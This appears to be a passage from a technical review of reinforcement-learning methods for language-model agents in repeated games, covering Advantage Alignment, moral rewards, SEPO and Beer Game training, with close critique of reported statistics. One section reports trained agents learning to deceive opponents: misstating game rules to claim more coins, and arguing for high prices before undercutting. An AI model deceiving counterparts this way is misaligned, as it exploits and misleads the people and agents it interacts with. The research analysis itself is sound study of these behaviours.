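Matching Pennies shows why always choosing the same action can be a bad target for training. Two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. Player A wins a point from Player B if the choices match, and loses one if they differ. If B plays heads with probability q, A can earn an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points a round by always playing heads, which is 0.4 points at q = 0.7. A player can avoid being exploited only by choosing each side half the time, in a way the opponent cannot predict.

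A model trained on examples that all say "heads" would choose heads in every round of every run, and an opponent that noticed would win every time. Examples split evenly between heads and tails could teach the model the right probabilities, but if it gave one side even a slightly higher probability, it would still pick that side every time at temperature 0.

When Huh and Mohapatra trained both players, the two earned roughly equal payoffs. They then trained only Player A to maximize its own payoff against a fixed, untrained copy of the model. The players exchanged two rounds of messages before choosing. Player A earned clearly more on average, so it had learned to exploit some pattern in the untrained model's play. Player A could still be exploitable itself, because if it won by favoring one side, a newly trained Player B could learn to exploit that habit.

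The main experiment used 16 training runs with 50 games each, but the results combine the outcomes from all of them. Equal average payoffs could come from players that randomize well in every game, or from eight runs in which the choices always match and eight in which they never do. Readers can't distinguish these cases or measure the variance between seeds without separate results for each run.

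### Lessons in the prompt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested what they call curriculum learning, which changed the models' prompts but not their weights. Groups of four models (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) played a ten-round public goods game in which they could pay to punish each other. Some groups first played one or more simpler games. After each simpler game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons from the record of play, and the software added these lessons to later prompts.

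Unlike most of the studies above, this one reports how much payoffs varied across about 30 runs per condition.

| Preparation | Mean payoff | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | 22.7 | 11% |
| One simpler game | 199.0 | 52.8 | 27% |
| Three simpler games, in random order | 182.0 | 39.8 | 22% |
| Three simpler games, in the planned order | 153.6 | 40.1 | 26% |

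The full curriculum clearly lowered payoffs. With just one simpler game, the drop in average payoff could be chance, but the standard deviation more than doubled. Part of this extra spread may come from differences in the lessons, since each group's lessons came from its own earlier games, while all groups without preparation started with the same instructions.

The content of the lessons mattered more than the earlier games. When generic advice such as "consider your options carefully" replaced the strategic lessons, the average payoff after the same games was 251.1. Madmoun and Lahlou found that 62% of the reasoning they examined from the full curriculum carried over pessimism from the earlier games, compared with less than 5% with generic lessons. The earlier games included very short Prisoner's Dilemmas, where defection makes sense, and the agents applied that conclusion to a longer game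 where they could punish defectors.

Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that simple messages may be more reliable than a curriculum, mainly because one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in a Stag Hunt. But coordination is easier in that game than in the public goods game with punishment, where messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff by 31%, from 184.4 to 127.5. The full curriculum lowered it by 27%.

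## Reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model how to play, whereas reinforcement learning gives it only rewards, and it has to find out which choices earn them. In a social dilemma, the model usually learns to defect, even if it cooperated before training. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the rewards, the way they are used to update the weights, or the opponents.

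All ± values in this section show the spread across training seeds, not how much a trained model's actions change from round to round.

### Learning against an opponent that also learns

Suppose two agents each cooperate in 70% of rounds, whatever the other has done. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, each earns 2.61 points a round. If one agent cut its cooperation to 40% while the other stayed at 70%, it would earn 3.12, so an update based on these games pushes it to cooperate less. But the other agent learns from the same games and makes the same change. With both at 40%, each earns 2.04.

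Each update fits the opponent in the recorded games, but that opponent has changed by the next games, a problem called non-stationarity. The agents keep shifting toward defection because it still earns more against an opponent that doesn't retaliate. Retaliation could stop this shift, but only if the agents already retaliate often enough to learn from the games that defecting loses them points later.

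In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of Gemma 2 2B models on 20-round games, with each model learning from its own points. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model also learns to predict its future rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pairs converged on mutual defection across five training seeds, with an average payoff of 1.

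The researchers trained ten pairs of agents on Chicken, where each player does best by going straight while the other swerves. Every pair converged on one of the two equilibria in which one agent goes straight and the other swerves. If half the pairs had reached each equilibrium, each agent's swerve rate would have averaged one half across pairs, even though its choices would have varied between seeds and hardly at all between the rounds of any one pair.

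Garcia Segura and colleagues also trained agents to take advantage of an opponent's learning. An ordinary learner updates its weights after every 20-round game. The other agent, the shaper, updates only after five games and aims for the highest total over all five. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes, so it can learn which early moves change the opponent's play to its advantage. Shapers steered ordinary learners into exploitable play in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the method also improved joint results in cooperative games.

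### How multi-agent GRPO works

Piche and colleagues first reported their experiments in November 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. Their baseline, multi-agent GRPO, uses the version of GRPO for repeated games described in the first section, with another learning agent as the opponent. In each training step, the agents play groups of complete ten-round games. Games in a group share the same random conditions, such as the cards each player receives. The software compares the results that followed each choice with those in the group's other games, then updates the weights for every token the agent wrote in that round.

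The random conditions also come from a seed, but this seed is separate from the training seed and determines only the chance events within a group of games.

The grouping matters most in Trust-and-Split, a game that Piche's group designed. In each round, two players each receive a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1 point. The players exchange messages and then each state how many coins they want. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims.

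If both players always claim everything, each gets five coins per hand, worth 50 points to the holder of the winning hand and 5 to the other. A player who wins seven of ten hands then earns 365 points, and one who wins three earns 185. Without grouping, training would credit the first player's choices for the 180-point difference, which came from luck. Grouping prevents this because the hands are the same in every game within a group.

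The comparison is less exact in later rounds. By round 8, one game in a group may have fallen into mutual defection while the others have not. A sensible choice in that game can then get a negative advantage because of earlier rounds.

### Collapse to greedy play

Piche and colleagues used multi-agent GRPO to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Trust-and-Split, and Split No-Comm. In Split No-Comm, players divide three kinds of items without exchanging messages and can see each other's values. Models from every family ended up playing greedily in all three games.

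In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started above the greedy payoff and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, Qwen models first rose above the greedy payoff and then fell back, while Llama and Gemma started low and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly told each other their hands but then claimed all the coins.

Within a single round, claiming all ten coins is always at least as good as any other claim. For example, if the other player claims all ten, a claim of c coins yields 10c/(10 + c), which is highest when c is 10. Two players who do this average (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 points a round, but they would average 50 if they gave all the coins to whoever valued them more.

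Over eight training seeds, greedy Qwen 2.5 7B agents earned 27.5 ± 0 in self-play, an almost perfect result by the measures of stability used so far. All eight runs reached the same average, and the agents' choices do not vary between rounds because they always claim everything. A player's reward still switches between 50 and 5, but only because of the cards. Although training was highly consistent, the agents earned little more than half of what they could have.

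### Rewarding the total

The simplest remedy is a system-level reward, which gives each agent the sum of both agents' points. This removes the dilemma in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating produces the higher total whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, the total is 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the other player defects, the totals are 5 and 2.

For the same reason, an agent trained on the total has no incentive to retaliate. Piche and colleagues found that such agents earned almost the maximum when playing each other in Trust-and-Split but did badly against greedy agents. The table also includes Advantage Alignment, the method they propose instead. Each figure is an average per round over 256 games for each of eight seeds.

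| Training method | Reward in self-play | Reward against greedy agents | Greedy agents' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 ± 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed points | 49.9 ± 0.1 | 17.5 ± 1.4 | 50.6 ± 0.3 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 ± 8.5 | 26.2 ± 1.4 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |

The 17.5 is lower than the 25 points an agent would average against a greedy opponent if it claimed all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one. So the agents trained on summed points must have given up coins in some rounds even when they held the winning hand.

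Summed rewards also gave a very small spread across seeds. Small spreads therefore occur with both the best and the worst self-play results, and they do not show how an agent will do against a different opponent.

### The Advantage Alignment update

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues developed the method for small neural networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They assume that the opponent tries to maximize its own rewards and favors actions that it expects to bring high rewards. An agent can then influence the opponent by changing the rewards for the opponent's actions. To encourage good treatment, the agent should help an opponent that has treated it well and hurt one that has treated it badly.

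Ordinary multi-agent GRPO multiplies each adjustment by the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

C(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) · A₁(k)].

- A₁(t) is how much better than expected the agent does from round t onwards. This is the ordinary part of the update.
- A₂(t) is the same quantity for the other agent.
- The sum in brackets adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds. It is positive if the game has gone well for the agent so far and negative if it has gone badly.
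- γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so recent rounds count more in the sum.
- β sets the strength of the whole added term. If β is zero, the update is ordinary multi-agent GRPO.

Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With these values, if the agent's advantages were +2 in round 1 and +1 in round 2, their discounted sum in round 3 is 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.52. If the agent then cooperates, with A₁ = −1 and A₂ = +2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 2.52 = 2.27. The total is −1 + 2.27 = +1.27, so training makes cooperation more probable, although the agent's own advantage alone would make it less probable.

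Reversing the signs of the earlier advantages, or of the current ones, gives the other cases.

| Earlier rounds | Choice now | Own advantage | Other's advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went well | Cooperate | −1 | +2 | +2.27 | +1.27 |
| Went well | Defect | +1 | −2 | −2.27 | −1.27 |
| Went badly | Cooperate | −1 | +2 | −2.27 | −3.27 |
| Went badly | Defect | +1 | −2 | +2.27 | +3.27 |

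Ordinary GRPO would favor defection whether the other player had treated the agent well or badly. Advantage Alignment favors cooperation after good treatment and defection after bad treatment, which is close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues trained small networks this way on 16-round games and found that, averaged over ten seeds, they learned roughly that strategy.

The agents become greedy if the strength β is too small, but if it is too large, they can increase the added term by doing badly themselves, because a negative sum multiplied by a negative A₂ is positive. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which a company would not normally have for a competitor's agent, though the finished model does not need them.

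Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero whenever both agents play a Nash equilibrium. They present this as an advantage because the method will not disturb a stable outcome. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term does not help a pair that has settled there.

### Higher rewards and a larger spread

Advantage Alignment agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other and with agents that always cooperated. Against an agent that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. In Split No-Comm, they averaged 109.8 ± 17.5 out of a possible 127.5 in self-play, compared with 82.5 for greedy agents.

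The trained agents were not entirely fair to generous partners. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134.0 against an agent that always cooperated, while that agent earned 102.7. They also lost slightly to greedy opponents in both negotiation games, though by far less than unconditional cooperators did. Prompting untrained models to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the other two games.

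Few, if any, of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split scored near the average of 41.6. If the two runs that became greedy earned 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46.3. The gap between these two groups alone gives a standard deviation of 8.1, close to the reported 8.5. The same calculation for Split No-Comm puts the six successful runs at an average of about 119 and gives a standard deviation of 15.8 across all eight, compared with the reported 17.5. The spread therefore comes mainly from two failed runs rather than from moderate differences between all eight.

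It also does not show how steadily any one agent plays. The clearest evidence of steadiness comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the trained agents averaged 2.96 points a round in self-play. The two players average at least half a point less in a round without mutual cooperation than in a round with it, so rounds without it made up at most 8% of the total.

Piche and colleagues trace the failed seeds to a technical fault. Systems for training language models often use one program to generate text and another to update the weights, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In the failed seeds this mismatch grew, the updates became unreliable, and the models stopped following the answer format. Because of the repeated attempts to get a valid answer, these models also received fewer updates in the same time. If this explanation is right, better software might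 remove much of the variance across seeds, but the researchers did not test a fix.

Advantage Alignment also failed when the researchers trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs, each with a different seed, broke down after about 400 training steps, when the model's word choices became much more random and its answers malformed. The researchers did not adjust the settings for Olmo, so the result does not show that the method cannot work on it. But all the successful results come from the Qwen 2.5 family.

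### What the opponent buffer and group baseline do

In ordinary self-play, an agent plays only against its latest version, so it can forget how to play against older ones. Piche and colleagues therefore kept a buffer of earlier versions and drew the opponent from it in half the games, on average. For the group baseline, they compared games with the same random conditions.

To see what each part contributes, the researchers removed one at a time and trained with three seeds. The figures are rewards in self-play.

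| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 111.4 ± 17.0 | 41.3 ± 8.1 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 ± 0.14 | 82.7 ± 0.2 | 42.1 ± 0.5 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 108.3 ± 17.3 | 27.0 ± 1.0 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 83.5 ± 2.8 | 29.0 ± 0.9 |

The buffer mattered most in Split No-Comm, where every seed became greedy without it. A likely reason is that an agent that regularly meets older, more varied opponents still sees games in which cooperation is beneficial. The buffer is not enough by itself, since every seed also became greedy with the buffer but without the alignment term.

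In Trust-and-Split, removing the buffer gave a slightly higher average and a much smaller spread. Three seeds are too few to show that the buffer causes instability there, since all three would succeed 42% of the time even if each had a one in four chance of failing.

The group baseline had its largest effect in Trust-and-Split, where cards and messages add the most noise. Without it, the agents barely improved on the untrained model. The baseline makes the estimate of which choices were good less noisy, which lets the agents learn. Variance across seeds was much larger with the baseline, because the agents then learned to cooperate in some seeds but not in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no cards or other external randomness, the baseline made no difference.

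### Training against a frozen opponent

If the opponent's weights stay fixed, its policy does not change while the learner trains, so the learner can search for whatever earns the most against it. The outcome then depends largely on how the opponent reacts to exploitation.

Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 7B agent in Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. In results averaged over three seeds, the small agent began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps, and the gap between their rewards kept growing.

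One of the agent's methods was to misstate the rules. When it had scissors and the larger model had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In the exchange that the paper prints, the model's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not mention that its partner might be lying. In a single training run, the agent also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, again at low reasoning effort, after about 150 steps. Neither test shows how these models would do with more reasoning or how the frontier models of late 2026 would respond.

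Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner, on average over eight seeds, found no way to exploit its opponent and learned to cooperate. Both learners were rewarded only for their own points, but they behaved differently because one opponent tolerated exploitation and the other retaliated. A selfish reward therefore does not always lead to greedy play. A longer search or a different training method might still find a way to exploit the Advantage Alignment agent.

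*GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) reports similar deception in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained against a frozen copy of itself. In one of the paper's games, two firms talk and then set prices over several rounds, and the firm with the lower price takes the whole market. A firm scores 0 for no profit, 0.5 for its share under perfect cooperation, and 1 for the full monopoly profit.

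The untrained model scored −0.12. Training with GRPO raised this to 0.22, and a multi-turn version of direct preference optimization raised it to 0.44. The higher-scoring agent argued for high prices in its messages and then undercut its opponent. Its score was below 0.5, so deception earned it less than honest mutual cooperation would have. Part of the reward was for moving the opponent into a position the agent could exploit, so the deception did not arise from profit alone.

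During training, the agent learned to earn higher profits against this opponent, but its predictions of the opponent became less accurate. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues do not report the spread across training seeds.

### Moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, changed the reward. They trained Gemma 2 2B on the Prisoner's Dilemma with PPO, against either tit-for-tat or another learning model, and averaged the results over five seeds. In their version of the game, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5.

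Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards. The selfish reward is the agent's own points. The deontological reward, named after the branch of ethics that judges actions by rules, is −3 whenever the agent defects against an opponent that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. The fourth reward is the agent's own points minus the same penalty for defecting. The table shows which choice gives the higher reward in the current round.

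| Reward | If the opponent cooperated last time | If the opponent defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | Defect | Defect |
| Penalty only | Cooperate | No difference |
| Sum of points | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Own points with the penalty | Cooperate | Defect |

The trained models largely followed this table. With the selfish reward, the model learned to defect against tit-for-tat. This is a mistake even for a selfish player if the game lasts more than a few rounds, because permanent defection earns about 1 point a round against tit-for-tat and permanent cooperation earns 3. The training probably credited each answer only with the points from its own round. Tennant and colleagues used a standard software library for PPO, and Garcia Segura and colleagues note that its default version does not handle decisions with later consequences.

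The combined reward produced cooperation about half the time, which could mean that some seeds cooperated and others defected, or that every seed did both. The reward favors copying the opponent's last move. Two players that do this keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, keep defecting after mutual defection, and swap moves every round if only one of them cooperated. Because each training episode began from a random previous round, such players would cooperate about half the time on average even with no variance across seeds.

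Behavior was less predictable where the reward made no difference. The model trained with only the penalty came to cooperate in general during training, but in later tests against a random opponent it mostly defected after a defection. It almost never broke its rule in training or in the tests.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could change a model trained to be selfish. They rewarded the model for its own points for 500 episodes and then gave it a moral reward for another 500. By the end of training, it cooperated less than a model that had received the moral reward throughout, but the two behaved similarly in later tests.

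The trained models then played four new games with new names for the actions. The rule against defecting on a cooperator carried over well. The utilitarian model also kept cooperating, even in a game where mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1, so it had learned to choose the cooperative action rather than to maximize the total score.

The models may have learned even that action partly as a label or a position in the payoff table. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the two action names from training, the selfish model appeared moral and the moral models appeared selfish. Reversing the order of both the rows and the columns of the table had a similar effect.

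The averages also exclude about one in six early training runs, in which the model never produced a valid action. The reported spread across seeds therefore covers only runs that worked at a basic level.

### A cost for harm to others

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, combined the agent's own points with three penalties. Their method, SEPO, uses the reward

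J = u − λₑe − λ꜀c − λₓx,

where u is the agent's average payoff, e is how much hostile opponents gain at its expense, c measures harmful collusion, and x is the harm to others. In a social dilemma, x is the shortfall from the highest possible total payoff. The λ values set the weight of each penalty. The researchers applied the method to Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 4 E4B after supervised fine-tuning on expert strategies. The table shows the results for an eight-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

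| Model and stage | Points per round | Hostile opponents' gain | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 1.64 | 5.00 | 0.146 |
| Qwen, after supervised fine-tuning | 1.77 | 3.13 | 0.278 |
| Qwen, after SEPO | 2.38 | 1.25 | 0.261 |
| Gemma, before training | 2.74 | 0.70 | 0.155 |
| Gemma, after supervised fine-tuning | 2.72 | 0.83 | 0.153 |
| Gemma, after SEPO | 2.75 | 0.70 | 0.159 |

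Qwen became much harder to exploit, but its harm to others rose from 0.146 to 0.261, even though harm was penalized. Resisting exploitation and avoiding harm conflict in this game. When the opponent defects, cooperating yields a total of 5 points and retaliating yields 2, so an agent that learns to defend itself lowers the total in those rounds.

GRPO compares games within a group, so a penalty that is the same for every game in the group has no effect on training. If four games earn 30, 24, 24 and 18 points and each loses 5 points to the penalty, the differences between them stay the same. Arumugam and colleagues recognize this and write that they compute the hostile opponents' gain separately for each game, so that it varies within the group.

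Their printed algorithm instead calculates all three penalties once for each training opponent and subtracts the same total from every game. It then subtracts the average over games in each round, which cancels the penalties again. If the software follows the printed algorithm, Qwen's improvement came from ordinary training on points against a varied set of opponents. Even if the hostile opponents' gain did vary between games, nothing in the paper's detailed description suggests that the penalty for harm did. A constant penalty could explain why harm barely fell between supervised fine-tuning and the end of SEPO training.

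SEPO made almost no difference for Gemma in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper also gives a second set of figures for Gemma's exploitability, 0.625 at every stage, but these lead to the same conclusion. SEPO did better in a negotiation over several kinds of items with private values. Supervised fine-tuning had made Gemma far too accommodating in that game, raising hostile opponents' gain from 0.06 to 6.03. SEPO brought the gain back down to 0.14 and increased Gemma's own payoff.

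In the same negotiation, Qwen's exploitability rose from 1.72 to 2.86 during SEPO training. The paper's main results cover each model only in the version of negotiation that suited it better, and an appendix has the rest.

Results can also change during training. In Kuhn Poker, a simple three-card poker game, hostile opponents gained 0.705 against Qwen before training, nothing after 75 training steps, and 0.847 by the last step. Whether training appears to succeed therefore depends on when the model is tested. This variation occurred within a single training run. Arumugam and colleagues report only one seed setting, so the variance across seeds is unknown.

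Qwen was trained on three games jointly, and all other training was done separately for each game. No model was tested on a game absent from training, so the results do not show whether resistance to exploitation transfers.

### Whether the learned behavior lasts over more rounds

The moral-reward tests lasted five rounds, the SEPO games four to eight, and the Advantage Alignment games ten. How well play in these short games predicts play in longer ones depends on what information the model is given.

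Tennant and colleagues include only the previous round in the prompt. The model therefore gets the same prompt in round 500 as in round 5 if the preceding pair of moves was the same, so its policy cannot drift as the history grows. The ordinary learners in the opponent-shaping study were also given only the last round. Garcia Segura and colleagues found similar results when they tested trained pairs in games of other lengths, as one would expect from such a prompt.

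Advantage Alignment agents see more of the past, so longer games could change their behavior. In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent punished its partner in round 7 for an earlier greedy claim and cooperated again in round 9, after the partner had done so. This is better than some untrained models, which retaliated endlessly after one defection, but it is a single game chosen as an illustration. Piche and colleagues also found no difference between training on games of fixed length and games of random length. That comparison tests whether agents exploit a known last round, but not whether cooperation would last for 100 rounds.

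In the 200-round games of Liu and colleagues, post-trained models cooperated less when they saw a longer history, but those models had not trained on the games. No one appears to have run the same test on models trained with Advantage Alignment.

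## Training on shared or separate experience

The Beer Game poses a different problem for reinforcement learning than a social dilemma does. Steady orders can lower every firm's costs at once, but each firm sees only its own stock and orders, and the added costs from a bad order appear weeks later, often at another firm. Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B to play the game. Training one model for all four firms lowered the supply chain's costs and made it steadier. Training a separate model for each firm made the chain perform worse than it did with no training.

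### How the training worked

In the successful experiment, copies of the same model ran the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each copy received information only about its own firm's situation, during training and afterwards. The training repeated four steps.

1. Software simulates customer demand, and the model plays a group of complete games, placing every firm's orders.
2. Each order receives a reward based on the costs that follow it.
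3. GRPO compares the rewards within the group to calculate each order's advantage.
4. A single update combines the experience of all four firms, and the updated model runs all four in the next games.

Long and colleagues chose GRPO because it does not need a second network to predict future rewards. They expected such predictions to be unreliable here, because a firm sees only a small part of the chain and its costs arrive late.

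Let R(i, k, t) be the reward for the order that firm k places in week t of game i. If the reward is the firm's own cost over the rest of a 25-week game, then

R(i, k, t) = −(firm k's costs in game i from week t to week 25).

In its standard form, GRPO turns this into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

A(i, k, t) = [R(i, k, t) − group average] / group standard deviation.

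Suppose four games have the same demand, and the wholesaler's costs from week 10 onwards are 120, 160, 160 and 200. The average reward is −160 and the standard deviation is 28.3, so the four orders in week 10 get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the order from the lowest-cost game more likely and the order from the highest-cost game less likely.

Because of the division, costs of 159, 160, 160 and 161 would give exactly the same advantages, although the differences between them might be pure chance. As training makes the games more alike, small accidental differences can therefore get as much weight as large ones did at the start.

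### Four ways to reward an order

The reward can include the costs of the whole chain or only those of the firm that placed the order, and it can cover the whole game or only the remaining weeks. Long and colleagues describe all four combinations.

Suppose a game costs the retailer 100 before week 10 and 150 from then on, and costs the whole chain 400 before week 10 and 600 from then on. The retailer's order in week 10 would get the following rewards.

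| | Whole game | Remaining weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs of all four firms** | −1,000 | −600 |
| **Retailer's own costs** | −250 | −150 |

An order in week 10 cannot change what happened in the first nine weeks, so counting the costs from those weeks only adds noise. If earlier costs vary between games with a standard deviation of 300, later costs vary with one of 100, and the two are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 316. Detecting the effect of one order during training would then take about ten times as many games as it would with the later costs alone.

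Deciding whether the reward should include the other firms' costs is harder. If the four firms' costs varied independently and by the same amount, their sum would have twice the standard deviation of one firm's costs, and training would need four times as many games to measure an order's effect on the firm that placed it. But a reward based on one firm's costs can encourage orders that harm the chain. Suppose the retailer orders ten extra cases as a precaution, which saves it 6 in expected backlog costs and adds 4 in storage, a net gain of 2. If the extra order leaves the wholesaler ten cases short for two weeks, the wholesaler pays 20. A reward based on the retailer's costs would encourage this order, even though it raises the chain's total costs by 18.

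The choice of reward also affects how the end of the game is treated. Beer ordered in the last three weeks arrives after week 25, too late to change the costs of the firm that ordered it. If the reward is based on a firm's own remaining costs, any advantage assigned to those orders is noise. They can still affect a reward based on system costs, because they may create a backlog at the supplier before the game ends.

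### Results over 30 games

Training lowered the average cost of the 25-week game and made extreme results much rarer.

| Qwen-3 4B, 30 runs | Before training | After training | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1,585 | 952 | 40% |
| Standard deviation | 406 | about 124 | about 70% |
| Coefficient of variation | 26% | 13% | half |
| Most expensive run | 2,847 | 1,353 | 52% |

The standard deviation after training is the mean multiplied by the coefficient of variation. It would be about 244 if it had fallen only in proportion to the mean, but it is lower, so the trained model is more consistent as well as cheaper. The variance fell by a factor of about 11, far more than chance would normally produce with 30 runs before training and 30 after. The most expensive run is also closer to the average, at 1.4 times the mean compared with 1.8 times before training.

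Long and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the original instability came from a lack of specialized skill rather than from randomness that can't be removed. The figures are compatible with that, but training can steady a chain either by teaching the model a rule that reacts less strongly to changes in incoming orders or by making it answer more consistently in the same situation. In the mathematical model described earlier, the variance of the factory's orders would fall from about 29 to 8 under a rule with no amplification, or to about 14 if the variance of the random errors at every firm were halved. Giving the model one recorded situation many times before and after training would show how much of the improvement came from less random answers.

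Training did not clearly improve consistency more than the spending limit did. The untrained model with a limit had a coefficient of variation of 12%, and 30 runs are too few to distinguish its standard deviation of about 150 from the trained model's 124. The average cost was lower with training, at 952 compared with about 1,240 under the limit. Adding the limit to the trained model brought only small further gains.

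These figures describe repeated games, so they do not include the variance between training seeds.

### Four models trained apart

In the contrasting experiment, Long and colleagues trained four separate copies of Qwen-3 4B, one for each firm. Each copy learned only from its own firm's storage and backlog costs, and the copies did not share rewards or updates.

When the firms were trained separately, the run-to-run variance of their orders fell slightly, but extreme orders still occurred and the spread remained wide in the later weeks. Their average cost was higher than with the untrained model. A spending limit made them more reliable, but the untrained model with the same limit was still the better choice.

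Long and colleagues conclude that firms need system-level feedback during training to learn to coordinate, and recommend a spending limit for firms that cannot get it.

### Why the comparison does not isolate the reward

According to the paper, the two experiments differ in both the reward and the number of models, so comparing them cannot show which difference caused the failure.

The case for system-level feedback is even weaker, because the main successful run rewarded each order based on the firm's own costs over the remaining weeks. Both experiments therefore used local costs, so the scope of the reward cannot explain why only one succeeded. The more likely causes are the shared weights and the pooled experience that comes with them.

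Pooling the firms' experience gives a model more to learn from. In a 25-week game, each of the four firms places 25 orders. A shared model learns from all 100, and a separate model learns only from its own firm's 25. The shared model is also trained on a wider range of situations, since a retailer's incoming orders usually vary much less than a factory's. A model trained only as a retailer may never learn what to do when its stock and backlog swing widely.

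Separate training also has more chances to go wrong. In Piche and colleagues' negotiation games, two of eight training runs produced a greedy model. If every training run had a one in four chance of producing a bad policy, four separately trained models would include at least one bad policy 68% of the time. A single erratic firm can disturb the whole chain. A shared model would fail only 25% of the time, although all four firms would then fail together. If the four separate models learn at the same time, each also has to adapt to three partners that are changing in different ways.

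Sharing weights only partly turns local costs into a system-level reward, even though a single update adds up the results of all four firms. Each firm's orders can affect its own costs and those of the other three, which makes 16 possible effects. Rewards based on a firm's own costs count only four of these, and adding the rewards together doesn't bring in the other 12. In the example of the precautionary order, the model would learn from the wholesaler's loss of 20 how to order as a wholesaler, but the loss would not count against the retailer's order that caused it.

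Three further runs would help to separate the causes:

- four separate models trained on system costs, which would test whether the reward can make up for separate weights;
- four separate models trained on local costs with four times as many games, which would test whether they simply had too little experience;
- one shared model trained on system costs for the remaining weeks, with everything else as in the main run, which would test what the wider reward adds.

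Each would need several training seeds, for the reasons given above.

The answer matters in practice because Long and colleagues list access to system-wide cost data as a main obstacle to training. If pooled experience is enough, companies could train a common model without basing any firm's reward on another firm's costs, though they would still have to share records of their decisions or updates to the model. A simulation already calculates every firm's costs, so the difficulty there is making it resemble the real supply chain.

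### Studies that vary one factor at a time

Two studies from 2026 come closer to separating the effect of the reward from the effect of sharing weights. Both are about teams of models that solve a problem together, rather than firms in a repeated game.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared training one policy for all agents with training a separate policy for each type of role. Each policy was an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model. In both cases, every agent received the same reward, which depended only on whether the team's final answer was correct. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO on mathematics and programming problems, using three ways of dividing the work.

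In one of the three arrangements, three voters solve a problem independently, then an aggregator chooses one of their answers or combines them. The table shows how often the team's final answer was correct at the best point in training.

| Task and model size | Untrained | Separate adapters | Shared adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6 billion parameters | 11.7% | 28.5% | 28.3% |
| Mathematics, 1.7 billion | 31.2% | 50.9% | 46.5% |
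| Mathematics, 4 billion | 53.0% | 68.2% | 59.4% |
| Programming, 0.6 billion | 6.9% | 13.1% | 11.7% |
| Programming, 1.7 billion | 12.7% | 18.9% | 16.7% |
| Programming, 4 billion | 26.6% | 32.2% | 29.7% |

Zeng and colleagues treat gaps below about two points as ties. By that standard, separate adapters did better in four of the six cases and tied in the other two. This gives some support to Long and colleagues' explanation, because it shows that agents with separate weights can learn to work together when they all receive a common reward. Local rewards therefore remain a possible reason for the failure in the Beer Game.

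The support is limited because sharing had a disadvantage here that it probably lacks in the Beer Game. The training averaged each answer's contribution over its length, so each token in a ten-token answer counted 500 times as much as a token in a 5,000-token solution. The aggregator and the other roles that make the final decision write much less than the agents that solve the problem, so they had too much influence on each update and the solvers learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues corrected this weighting, the shared policy learned as fast as the separate ones and reached the same peak. The four firms in the Beer Game all answer the same kind of question in the same format, so their answers should differ much less in length.

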